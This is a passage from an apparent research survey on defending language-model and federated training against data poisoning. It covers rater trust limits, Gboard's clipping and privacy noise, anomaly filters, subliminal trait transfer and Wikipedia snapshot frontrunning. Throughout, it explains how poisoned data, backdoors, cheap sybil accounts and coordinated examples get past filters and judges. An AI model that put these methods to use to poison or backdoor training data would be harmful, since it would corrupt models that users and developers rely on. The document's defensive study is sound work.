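An attacker with n accounts can then do at most c in total net damage, however few honest raters there are. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001. A rater whose past ratings have reduced the prediction error by 0.4 could do up to 0.401 in damage on the next item.

This example also shows that the limit is weak against targeted attacks. It applies to net damage, so an attacker can gain influence by rating a hundred other items helpfully, then use all of it to distort the one she cares about. The proof also covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. Resnick and Sami name its effect on later predictions as an unsolved problem, and in retraining nearly all of the effect comes later. The operator rarely learns the true answer to each question and can't easily tell how far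 one contributor moved the model. The limit therefore doesn't carry over to a chatbot, though the idea of letting influence grow with proven usefulness still applies.

### The cost to honest newcomers

A system that distrusts new accounts also ignores honest new users. Resnick and Sami proved that some of this loss is unavoidable, because no method can reliably tell a well-informed newcomer from someone guessing at random until that person has rated many items. The information that the limiter discards from each honest rater grows with log(n/c). If c is 1, the limiter discards about twice as much from each newcomer to protect against a million accounts as it does to protect against a thousand, and it would have to ignore everyone to protect against an unlimited number.

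Many users never leave the newcomer stage. In the email data, few of the reliable reporters were active on most days. When the system required only one trusted report, a trusted group of 34,803 people, less than 1% of all accounts, covered 43.8% of the spam campaigns that the existing filter had missed. Coverage dropped sharply when the system required more than one. Hearts on Meta AI's answers are even rarer, so most people will never leave enough of them for a useful record.

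The operator can quarantine a newcomer's data until the newcomer has enough of a track record to judge it by. This avoids deleting good data just because its author is new, but the data is older by the time it reaches training.

### Noisy raters and hostile ones

Recent research has added reliability estimates to preference tuning for language models. Most of it deals with people who make mistakes, and its results provide little evidence about people who deliberately give false feedback.

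*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, using each estimate to improve the other. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. One of its datasets had 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. On a test of difficult requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 43.7% with standard DPO and 46.6% with the new weights. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

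These annotators were honest but inconsistent. Most of the few with very low reliability scores had labelled too little for a stable estimate, so a system that treated low scores as a sign of malice would have wrongly flagged its newest contributors. The method also needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which seldom happens when users rate their own chats.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) avoid that requirement in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* by weighting each comparison instead of each person. They flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a small language model on the result. Their model won 55.1% of the time against a model trained with DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels won 34.5%. However, the method flagged less than a third of the flipped labels, along with more than a tenth of the correct ones.

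A single vote is limited evidence of whether the voter is lying. If 73% of honest people would prefer answer A, a vote for B may be a lie or may come from the other 27%. Luo and colleagues show that where lies and honest votes are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test gets 27% of such cases wrong. Their method also needs a first round of ordinary training that already points roughly in the right direction. They warn that a minority of flipped labels can spoil this starting point if the flips are tied to some feature of the examples, which is how a targeted attacker flips labels.

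Tests with hostile raters are rarer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training simulated robots in which trust in a rater can be negative, so that the model learns the opposite of what that rater said. In preliminary tests on artificial data, with three reliable raters and one who always lied, the method found the right goal in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three liars, it failed in all 200, because it trusted the liars and inverted the honest rater's judgments. In a larger test with ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones and was near chance when the numbers were equal.

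Hosseini and colleagues tested raters who lied at random part of the time. These raters did not mislead the model, but their trust scores were near zero or slightly positive, so the method no longer identified them as hostile. An attacker who rated everything honestly except one product or one politician would appear even more trustworthy, and none of these studies tested that attack on a language model.

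Relying on an honest majority is also a problem when accounts are easy to create, because sybil accounts can become the majority. Trust scores therefore work best alongside a cap on contributions from every account, even trusted ones, and tests that compare trial models trained with and without one source's data.

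## Limiting each contributor: Google's Gboard keyboard

A contribution cap applies to every account regardless of its record, so an operator can use one without knowing anything about the contributor. Google knows little about the people whose typing trains the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Google's engineers can't read the text used to train them, so they can't pick out strange examples or pass them to a reviewer. Much of the protection therefore has to come from limiting how much any one phone can change the model.

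### What happens to a phone's update

For years Google trained these models by federated learning, in which the phones do the training and the text never leaves them. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models built this way. In each round, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones. Each phone trains its copy on its user's typing and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

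Google limits each phone in two ways and then adds noise. The first limit is clipping. An update's size is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and the phone shrinks any update larger than a threshold C:

clipped update = update × min(1, C ÷ size of update)

For British English, the limit C was 5, so an update of size 20 was scaled down to 5, while one of size 3 was left unchanged. One phone could therefore shift the average of 6,500 updates by at most 5 ÷ 6,500, or about 0.0008, whatever its user typed.

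The other limit is a timer that makes each phone wait between 48 and 144 hours after taking part before it can do so again. Without it, a phone that sits on a charger all day could join far more often than the rest.

The server then adds random noise to the running total of the updates, with a standard deviation of 7 × C, or 35 when C is 5. In any given direction, the noise is typically seven times as large as the most one phone can contribute in a round. But seven phones contributing in the same direction can match it, and they can repeat this in later rounds, while the noise's direction is random.

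The published settings vary considerably by language. The last column, ρ, measures how much the finished model can depend on one phone, and a lower value means a stricter limit.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Timer | Fewest rounds between turns | Most turns per phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 48 hours | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
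| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

In the published algorithms, the phone clips its own update and runs the timer. This is enough for privacy, since an honest user's phone follows the rules, but it is weaker against poisoning, because an attacker who has taken over the phone's software could skip the clipping and ignore the timer unless the server checks. Xu and colleagues give their guarantee only for phones that follow the rules. For two models they also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server could not have checked the size of any single update.

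Google has since moved these limits off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data, and training runs on servers whose hardware stops the operator from reading the data. Outsiders can inspect the program those servers are allowed to run. The paper presents the change as a gain in privacy and speed, but it should also help against poisoning. An attacker can still submit false text, but can no longer send an arbitrary update or ignore the clipping.

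The new system also spaces out each phone's turns better, because it has all the uploads before training starts. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone had taken part more than 3 times, with at least 1,822 rounds between turns. Under the old system, the maximum was 8 times and the minimum gap was 561 rounds. In a live test, an English model from the new system had a ρ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the production model, and users typed just as fast with either model.

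### Capping volume and capping influence

Most operators who use a cap count examples. If each account may contribute c examples and an attack needs N of them, then:

accounts needed = N ÷ c, rounded up

In one of the MIT experiments, an attack worked with about 100 votes. An attack that needs 100 votes takes 20 accounts if each account is capped at 5 votes, and 100 accounts if the cap is 1.

This cap on volume is easy to apply and explain, but two examples can have very different effects on a model, and the operator may magnify some of those effects, as Meta's team did when it raised the proportion of hearts a hundredfold. A cap on influence limits how far one contributor's data can move the model, however much data there is. Under clipping, a phone with 10,000 poisoned sentences has the same maximum effect in a round as a phone with ten.

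*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes two ways to limit each user's contribution. The developer can select at most b examples per user before training, or use a training algorithm that applies a limit itself. The second option usually needs more computing because the algorithm has to keep each user's effect separate until clipping it.

Counting each person's records is harder when a record, such as a group chat, belongs to several people. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) counts each record towards the limit b of everyone involved, then tries to keep as many records as possible without anyone exceeding that limit.

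### What the privacy guarantee says about poisoning

Clipping and noise together provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on one person. In its pure form, adding or changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Differential privacy is meant to stop outsiders from working out who was in the data, but it also limits how much any one person can steer the result.

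Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this to groups. Replace the honest contributors with attackers one at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability of the attacker's preferred outcome by at most e^ε, so after k replacements:

probability with k attackers ≤ e^(kε) × probability without them

Suppose an honestly trained model has a 1% chance of recommending a certain fraudulent website. The table shows the highest probability that the bound allows.

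| ε | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 10 attackers | 50 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 12% | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a value above 100%. With an ε of 0.1, which is very strict for machine learning, the bound is useful against ten attackers but gives no limit for fifty.

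The number k counts whatever unit the guarantee protects. Ma and colleagues protected single examples, so an account with c examples counts c times, and the exponent for k such accounts becomes k × c × ε. A guarantee for single examples therefore extends to accounts only if the number of examples per account is capped.

Gboard's noise follows a normal distribution, which gives a slightly different guarantee, and that is why Google reports ρ. For this kind of noise the corresponding limit is:

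highest probability = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + k × √(2ρ))

Here p is the probability without attackers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the new English model, where ρ is 0.215, one phone could raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 5%, three phones to at most 36% and five phones to at most 83%. For the older production model, the limit for three phones is already 86%. The guarantee therefore meaningfully limits a single phone but offers almost no protection against a handful of the millions of phones in the system.

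These figures are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far short of them. Ma and colleagues' own attacks achieved less than the theory allowed, but they worked once the attacker could poison enough examples. Experiments would be needed to show whether a few thousand phones could damage Gboard.

### How much damage a realistic attacker does

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues objected that research on poisoning federated learning assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Some attacks needed a quarter of all participants, which would be 250 million phones for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations. The team, which included Google researchers, suggested that attackers might realistically poison the data on 0.1% of devices. They suggested 0.01% for attackers who break into the software and write the updates themselves, which is much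 harder.

They then simulated indiscriminate attacks on three tasks. Even with plain averaging and no clipping, image recognition accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of devices had poisoned data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent malicious updates. On a shopping dataset, malicious updates reduced accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwriting recognition, the paper's introduction reports losses of 2 points from poisoned data and 10 from malicious updates, but its results section reports about 5 and 2.

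Clipping, which limits the size of each device's update, prevented most of this damage. With clipping, attacks from as many as 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Elaborate filters did no better when attackers controlled a realistic share of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that a reasonable limit on how much data each device trains on was enough to stop attackers who could only poison data.

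They say plain averaging is resilient because the server samples so few devices that most rounds include no attacker. This fits their simulations, which used 25 to 50 devices per round, better than it fits Gboard. If 0.01% of devices are malicious, a round of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing none, but a round of 6,500 has only a 52% chance. Clipping matters much more at Gboard's scale, because without it a single huge update could wreck the model.

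The same percentage can also mean very few phones when a model is trained on a small group. In an app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap phone. The model for Portugal draws on about 830,000 phones, so 0.01% is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,000.

Later work has mostly supported the finding on indiscriminate attacks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested both indiscriminate attacks and backdoors with 1% to 10% malicious participants, chosen at random each round. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became unstable, failed, or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

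The stronger challenge comes from targeted attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not cover. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limits known backdoors and that adding a little noise helps further, but it warned that attackers might design better updates within the limit. *Neurotoxin* (2022) tested backdoors on tasks that included next-word prediction, with clipping as tight as training could tolerate. With 40 poisoned updates, even the standard attack worked every time on every trigger, in a process that handled up to 22,000 updates.

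That is under 0.2% of the updates, but the result is less alarming for Gboard than this figure suggests. The 22,000 updates were spread over 2,200 rounds, or about ten devices per round, so each poisoned update made up a tenth of its round's average. In Gboard it would make up one part in 6,500. The same caution applies to *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), which reports that one malicious participant in ten could make a model leak other participants' secrets, and that differential privacy as currently deployed does not prevent this kind of attack. There is good evidence that clipping protects a large system against indiscriminate attacks by a tiny minority, but these studies don't establish whether it also protects rounds as large as Gboard's against targeted attacks.

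### The price of another account

All the reassuring results depend on the attacker controlling a small share of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator already keeps out fake (sybil) accounts, and said that a company facing millions of them should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, examined what happens if it doesn't. They assumed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app with real user data on it. A hijacked genuine participant therefore costs $100 and a fake one $1. They simulated 1,000 genuine participants training an image classifier with clipped updates, and gave the attacker 10% of the total:

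| Attacker's participants | Cost | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 5 hijacked and 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 hijacked | $10,000 | 41.7% |

In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, a similar classifier reached 86.6% without an attack. Clipping alone therefore fails badly when fake participants are cheap and the operator lets them in. In the mixed attack, the attacker used data from the five hijacked devices to generate realistic data for the fakes. This did most of the damage of the full attack for a twentieth of the price. Mozaffari and colleagues think Gboard is well protected against large numbers of fakes, but that apps built on third-party code may not be.

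Many services that collect ratings or corrections ask for much less proof than that. A common check is a code sent by text message, and sellers offer ways to pass it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a University of Cambridge index that tracks daily prices for these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the average price was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.08 for Facebook and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

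Prices also depend on the country. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists almost $5 for a Japanese number and about $3 for an Australian one, as SIM cards in both countries cost more and face tighter rules. The next table applies such prices to an attack that needs 100 examples.

| What each account needs | Price each | Cap of 5 (20 accounts) | Cap of 1 (100 accounts) |
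|---|---|---|---|
| Text code for X or Instagram | $0.10 | $2 | $10 |
| Text code for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $20 | $102 |
| Text code to a Japanese number | about $5 | $100 | $500 |
| A separate cheap phone | about $25 | $500 | $2,500 |

Lowering the cap from five examples to one makes the attack five times as expensive, while requiring a real phone instead of a text code makes it 250 times as expensive. An operator with a weak identity check will therefore gain more from improving the check than from lowering the cap. The totals are low estimates because they leave out the work of running the accounts and avoiding detection.

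On Android, Google can use attestation, in which the phone's system provides evidence that the device is genuine and its software is unmodified. Checking official identity documents is stricter, but it doesn't stop people from selling accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that sells TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name registration.

### What honest users lose

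A cap on volume discards data from the people who contribute most. Suppose 900 users send 2 corrections each and 100 users send 50 each. A cap of 5 per user keeps 2,300 of the 6,800 corrections, and the heavy users' share falls from 74% to 22%. If only those users work with medical terms, the model loses most of the data it could learn those terms from.

Loosening the cap can make the result less accurate when the operator also adds noise. Liu (2022) points out in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* that the noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contributor, so a few very active people can degrade the result for everyone. One compromise is to set each day's cap at a chosen percentile of that day's activity, as *Click Without Compromise* (2024) does for measuring advertising. To guard against poisoning, the cap would also need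 a fixed ceiling, because someone with many busy accounts could push the percentile up.

Clipping shrinks a large contribution instead of deleting it, but it affects many honest users. Xu and colleagues based the British English threshold on an estimate of the median update, so roughly half of the phones would have had their updates reduced. Phones whose users write a lot or write unusually probably lose the most. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes more generally that limits cut off the tail of the data, which may be its most interesting part.

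Small language groups have a further disadvantage, because their phones must be reused sooner. Portugal's model had 830,000 phones available and used 6,500 in each round, so it could go at most 128 rounds before reusing a phone. Some phones contributed up to eight times, and the model had the weakest privacy guarantee of the thirteen next-word models that Xu and colleagues list. Brazil's model had twenty times as many phones and one of the stronger guarantees.

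The noise had surprisingly little effect on how often users picked the model's suggestions. In live tests, users in the United States picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the earlier model without privacy protection, and users in Brazil picked them 0.18% more often. The main drawback was the extra computing needed to offset the noise. In tests on several languages, a model trained with 6,500 phones per round and the full noise was about as good as one trained with 500 phones per round and a thirteenth of the noise.

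Any cap also requires the operator to know which records come from the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that this conflicts with collecting as little personal data as possible, because the operator has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete. Gboard avoids part of the problem by counting phones instead of people, but someone with two phones can then contribute up to the cap on each.

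## Filtering anomalies: spam and film-review classifiers

An anomaly filter screens examples by their content, so it can be used without identifying the sender. Operators who use one assume that poisoned examples must look unusual to change what a model learns.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested that assumption on two text classifiers, one that detects spam in emails from the company Enron and one that separates positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. The study is eight years old, and its models are simple linear ones that give each word a weight and classify a text by whether its weights add up to more or less than zero. It still matters because the researchers designed their attacks to evade the filters, which most earlier work had not done.

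### Five definitions of an outlier

The classifier treats each text as a list of word counts, x, with a label, y, of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A filter gives every example an anomaly score. In these experiments the operator discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trained on the rest.

| Filter | What it removes | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Examples far from the average of their class | ‖x − μ_y‖ |
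| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line between the two class averages | size of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y), ignoring its sign |
| Training loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | max(0, 1 − y × (θ · x)) |
| Low-rank projection | Examples that the data's main patterns cannot reproduce | ‖x − projection of x onto those patterns‖ |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples with few others close by | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

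Here μ_y is the average of the examples labelled y, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, θ is the list of word weights in a model trained without a filter, and the double bars mean length.

Suppose a classifier counts only the words "free", "meeting" and "report". The average normal email has counts of 0, 3 and 1, and the average spam email has 3, 0 and 1. An email labelled normal with counts of 0, 3 and 9 is 8 units from its class centre, but its slab score is 0 because "report" does not help to separate the classes. Another email labelled normal, with counts of 3, 1 and 1, is 3.6 units from the centre, but its slab score is 15 because its counts are closer to those of spam. The centre filter would remove the first email before the second, and the slab filter would do the reverse.

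### Old attacks failed and new ones got through

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. One earlier method, even with some improvements, raised the error on the Enron emails only to 10% against the loss filter. An operator who tested only existing attacks would have concluded that filtering worked well.

The attacks designed with the filters in mind did much more damage. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron, the attacker added about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean ones, and mistakes on the 1,035 test emails rose from about 30 to about 245. The researchers ran the filters one at a time, and these figures come from whichever filter limited the attack most. Each filter discarded about 213 emails, more than the attacker had sent, so the attack did not succeed by sending more emails than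 the filter could remove.

Coordinated poisoned examples can each look normal because a filter compares them with data that includes the others. The nearest-neighbour filter does not flag a poisoned email if its neighbours are also poisoned. A group of similar examples can also lower its projection-filter scores by becoming one of the data's main patterns, or its loss-filter scores by causing the model to fit the whole group. Anomaly filters work best against independent faults, such as a broken sensor or a careless user, rather than an attacker's coordinated submissions.

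The centre and slab filters are harder to manipulate in this way, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. But they accept everything within a certain distance, so the attacker can choose the most damaging examples inside that limit. The centre filter was still essential, because without it a poisoned example could be arbitrarily extreme. The slab and loss filters each lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points, while removing the nearest-neighbour and projection filters would have made no difference.

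The attacker in these tests had the large advantage of knowing the honest training data, the test set and the operator's training procedure. Koh and colleagues justify this by arguing that a defence should hold even against a well-informed attacker. When they changed the operator's training procedure without adjusting the attack, the attack still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. An operator may therefore gain something by keeping its training settings private. The attacker could also submit any list of word counts, including lists that no grammatical sentence would produce. A person might have noticed such emails, and a product that accepts only real messages would have rejected some of them.

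The results also depended heavily on the task. The same kind of attack barely affected a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. In 2017 the same three researchers had proved that no attack of this size could do much damage on that task if the operator used the centre and slab filters together. That guarantee covers only overall accuracy on one easy dataset, so it offers no protection against a targeted attack.

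### When data arrives in a stream

Koh and colleagues assumed that the operator had all the data at once. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied classifiers that update after every example, and asked how quickly an attacker could push such a model towards a chosen target. They assumed that the operator had built the filter from clean starting data that the attacker could not alter.

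The simplest filter they examined rejects any example whose overall size, ‖x‖, exceeds a limit R. They proved that it never stops the attack. The number of poisoned examples that is enough to bring the model within a distance ε of the target is roughly:

C × log(size of the target model ÷ ε)

Because of the logarithm, getting ten times closer always takes the same number of extra examples. A lower limit makes C larger and slows the attack, but it also rejects more legitimate data.

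The centre and slab filters can do better if they are strict enough. If the threshold is so loose that an example with all its features near zero can pass, the attacker can again reach the target quickly. If the threshold is tight enough, and the target lies in the opposite direction from what the model learns from honest data, no number of poisoned examples will move the model to it. The slab filter was the strongest in the experiments. On some datasets it could block the attack while admitting 70% to 80% of honest examples.

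This guarantee rules out only one target model, and an attacker might be satisfied with a smaller change. It also holds only while the clean starting data remains representative. If the operator updates the filter with recent examples because language or products have changed, poisoned examples that got in earlier can influence the new thresholds.

Wang and colleagues then tested a less powerful attacker, who knew only past data and supplied 10% of the stream at positions he could not choose. The damage depended on how hard the task was. Error rates were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features, because the clean examples quickly reversed the effect of the poisoned ones. On film reviews, the attacker could cause more mistakes than the number of examples he submitted. The best filter threshold usually kept 70% or 90% of the data. Stricter filters removed so many clean examples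 that the model learned too slowly, and looser ones let the poisoned examples degrade the model too quickly.

### Bounds against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who can use the product can watch how it changes after each update and adjust their next submissions. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) computed certified bounds on the damage such an attacker can do, meaning proven upper limits that hold whatever strategy the attacker follows.

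A simple case shows how a ceiling is possible. Suppose a system estimates an average by moving a small step towards each new value. The true average is 0, each value has a 2% chance of being poisoned, and the filter rejects anything more than 10 units from the true average. The honest values pull the estimate back towards 0, and the poisoned ones can pull it only so far, so in the long run:

average shift ≤ chance of poison × largest distance the filter allows = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2

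Watching the estimate does not help the attacker exceed this limit on the average shift. Filters and contribution caps work well together because, under the formula, halving either the allowed distance or the attacker's share of the data halves the possible shift.

Bose and colleagues bounded quantities that are harder to calculate, including the squared error of such an estimate and the loss of a linear classifier. They tested the classifier bounds on pairs of images with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and every attack they tried did less damage than the bound allowed. They also tested a small reward model that used features from an older language model. Some training settings left it vulnerable to attack, while others gave much lower bounds.

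The proof assumes that each example has the same fixed chance of being poisoned, so it does not cover an attacker who sends a burst of submissions from new accounts. It also assumes a limit on how extreme each example can be. The worked-out bounds apply only to estimates of an average and to linear models. The method cannot yet certify a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings.

Among other settings, Bose and colleagues adjusted regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation often made poisoning worse because the model then fitted the honest data less well, even though the penalty limits how strongly a model reacts to any one example. An operator would have to measure its effect on their own system before relying on it as a defence.

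### Judging quality and judging safety

Developers of language models often score training examples for quality, using simple rules or another language model, and keep only the best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, examined whether this filtering also removes poison. It removed many openly harmful examples, which tended to get low scores, but the results varied between filters, and some harmful examples survived even strict filtering. In one case, a filter discarded harmless examples faster than harmful ones, which raised the proportion of harmful text in the remaining data.

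Harmless-looking examples that weakened the model's safety training were a bigger problem. Their quality scores largely overlapped with those of ordinary data, so a filter strict enough to remove them would have removed much of the good data too. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a chatbot on sets of 100 high-scoring examples, some from ordinary data that nobody had tampered with, and found that it then gave more harmful answers. A quality score measures how well an example is written, which can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

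### Traits that the text does not show

Inspecting content is even less useful when the content has no visible connection to the behaviour. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model made to prefer dogs writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer dogs as well.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in ordinary language. The researchers trained models on paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal, after strict checks had removed any that changed the original meaning. The trained models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. The evidence is limited to cases where the model that wrote the paraphrases and the model trained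 on them were the same. It still matters for products that collect written corrections, because a user can paste in text from any model, and a filter can detect only that the correction is accurate.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of data filters. On a standard poisoned dataset with a suspicious trigger word, a word-frequency filter and a language model judge each caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The researchers then tested a subtler dataset of short, ordinary answers that carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. No version of either filter caught more than 6% of it, even when they told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted.

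The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's target as its favourite after training on the data that each defence let through.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge informed about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
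| Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Even so, most filters did little better than random removal. Rewriting every answer with another model had the largest effect on every target except Stalin, where the classifier succeeded completely, but it did not reliably remove the preference. The clustering result is also a reason not to rely too much on the speech-command experiment by Thebaud and colleagues, where clustering stopped almost the whole attack. The clap gave that poison a distinct pattern, while here the poison was spread thinly over thousands of unremarkable answers.

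These tests were unusually hard on the filters because in most of them every example in the dataset was poisoned, which left no suspicious minority for a filter to find. Draganov and colleagues also found that the poisoned share of the data determined how well the attack worked. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. By contrast, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a fixed number of documents. Someone who controls a few hundred examples in a batch of a million would probably gain little from Draganov's attack, and contribution caps should work well against it. The danger is greater for a developer who accepts a whole dataset from a single supplier.

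Votes can also carry hidden traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and a second model with a favourite animal choose between them. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted its preference towards that animal, although the lists had nothing to do with animals and each choice carried only one bit of information. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and in some cases it grew after a second round. However, the biased model made every choice and could calculate exact probabilities for each list, which gave it far more control than an ordinary user has when clicking thumbs up or down.

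### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

If the content looks harmless, the operator can instead try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three small language models that had learned a favourite animal from lists of numbers, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*

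In one model, removing the highest-scoring examples eliminated a learned preference for dogs but worked less well for elephants. In another model, ranking whole examples was almost useless for every animal except dogs. Masking individual tokens, so that the model did not learn from them, generally worked better than removing whole examples. This suggests that the trait comes mostly from a few tokens scattered over many examples, and that averaging over an example hides them. The researchers could not explain why the methods worked in some cases and failed in others.

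Attribution also requires the operator to know which behaviour to look for, and the team calculated its scores from a model that already had the preference. Attribution is therefore more useful for cleaning a batch after someone has noticed a problem than for screening new data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method, SALVE, puts such hidden effects into words, and it detected traits in preference data that looked unrelated to them. The traits, which included excessive flattery, had carried over to several models. Such a tool could describe what a batch teaches, and reviewers could then test that description on a trial model.

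### Honest data that looks strange

Anomaly filters remove legitimate data even when there is no attack. A rule that discards the most unusual 5% of each class will discard 5% of a clean batch. In the tests by Draganov and colleagues, the word-frequency filter removed 3.6% of a clean dataset and the uninformed judge removed 7.8%. The judge flagged at most 1.2% of the subtly poisoned datasets, a smaller share than it removed from the clean one.

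Even these low rates remove many honest examples when a batch is large. In a batch of 1 million examples, a judge that wrongly removes 7.8% discards about 78,000 honest ones. If the batch also contained 250 poisoned examples and the judge caught them all, only about one in 300 of the removed examples would be poisoned, and few teams could review them all by hand.

The average false rejection rate also doesn't show which honest data the filter removes. Suppose an operator collects 10,000 fault reports, and 50 of them describe a dangerous new fault. A filter that removes the most unusual 5% discards 500 reports, which may include all 50. If it does, the false rejection rate would still be about 5%, but the next model would learn nothing about the new fault. The same can happen with other rare but valid data, such as a minority dialect or a sensor recording from an unusual storm.

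A wave of reports about a new fault can resemble a coordinated attack, just as a burst of honest votes after a news event can. While the rejected reports stay in quarantine, the operator can look for evidence from outside the batch, such as an engineer's inspection or readings from other devices. The operator can also test the filter in advance on confirmed rare events from earlier years and count how many it would have removed. If the filter rejects most of them, a low average false rejection rate does not justify using it.

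## Delaying inclusion: Wikipedia snapshots and time-stamped data

Delayed inclusion makes every record wait, whether or not a filter has flagged it, so that evidence from outside the batch has time to arrive. Wikipedia is useful for studying such waiting periods because volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but language models train on occasional snapshots of the site.

### How a snapshot preserves a bad edit

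The Wikimedia Foundation forbids crawling of the live Wikipedia site and publishes complete snapshots for developers to download. If a vandal changes a page just before the foundation copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this frontrunning and estimated how often it would succeed.

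The timing was easy to predict. Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of pages in order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace barely changed from one snapshot to the next, so for any page:

next copying time ≈ start of next snapshot + (page's last copying time − start of last snapshot)

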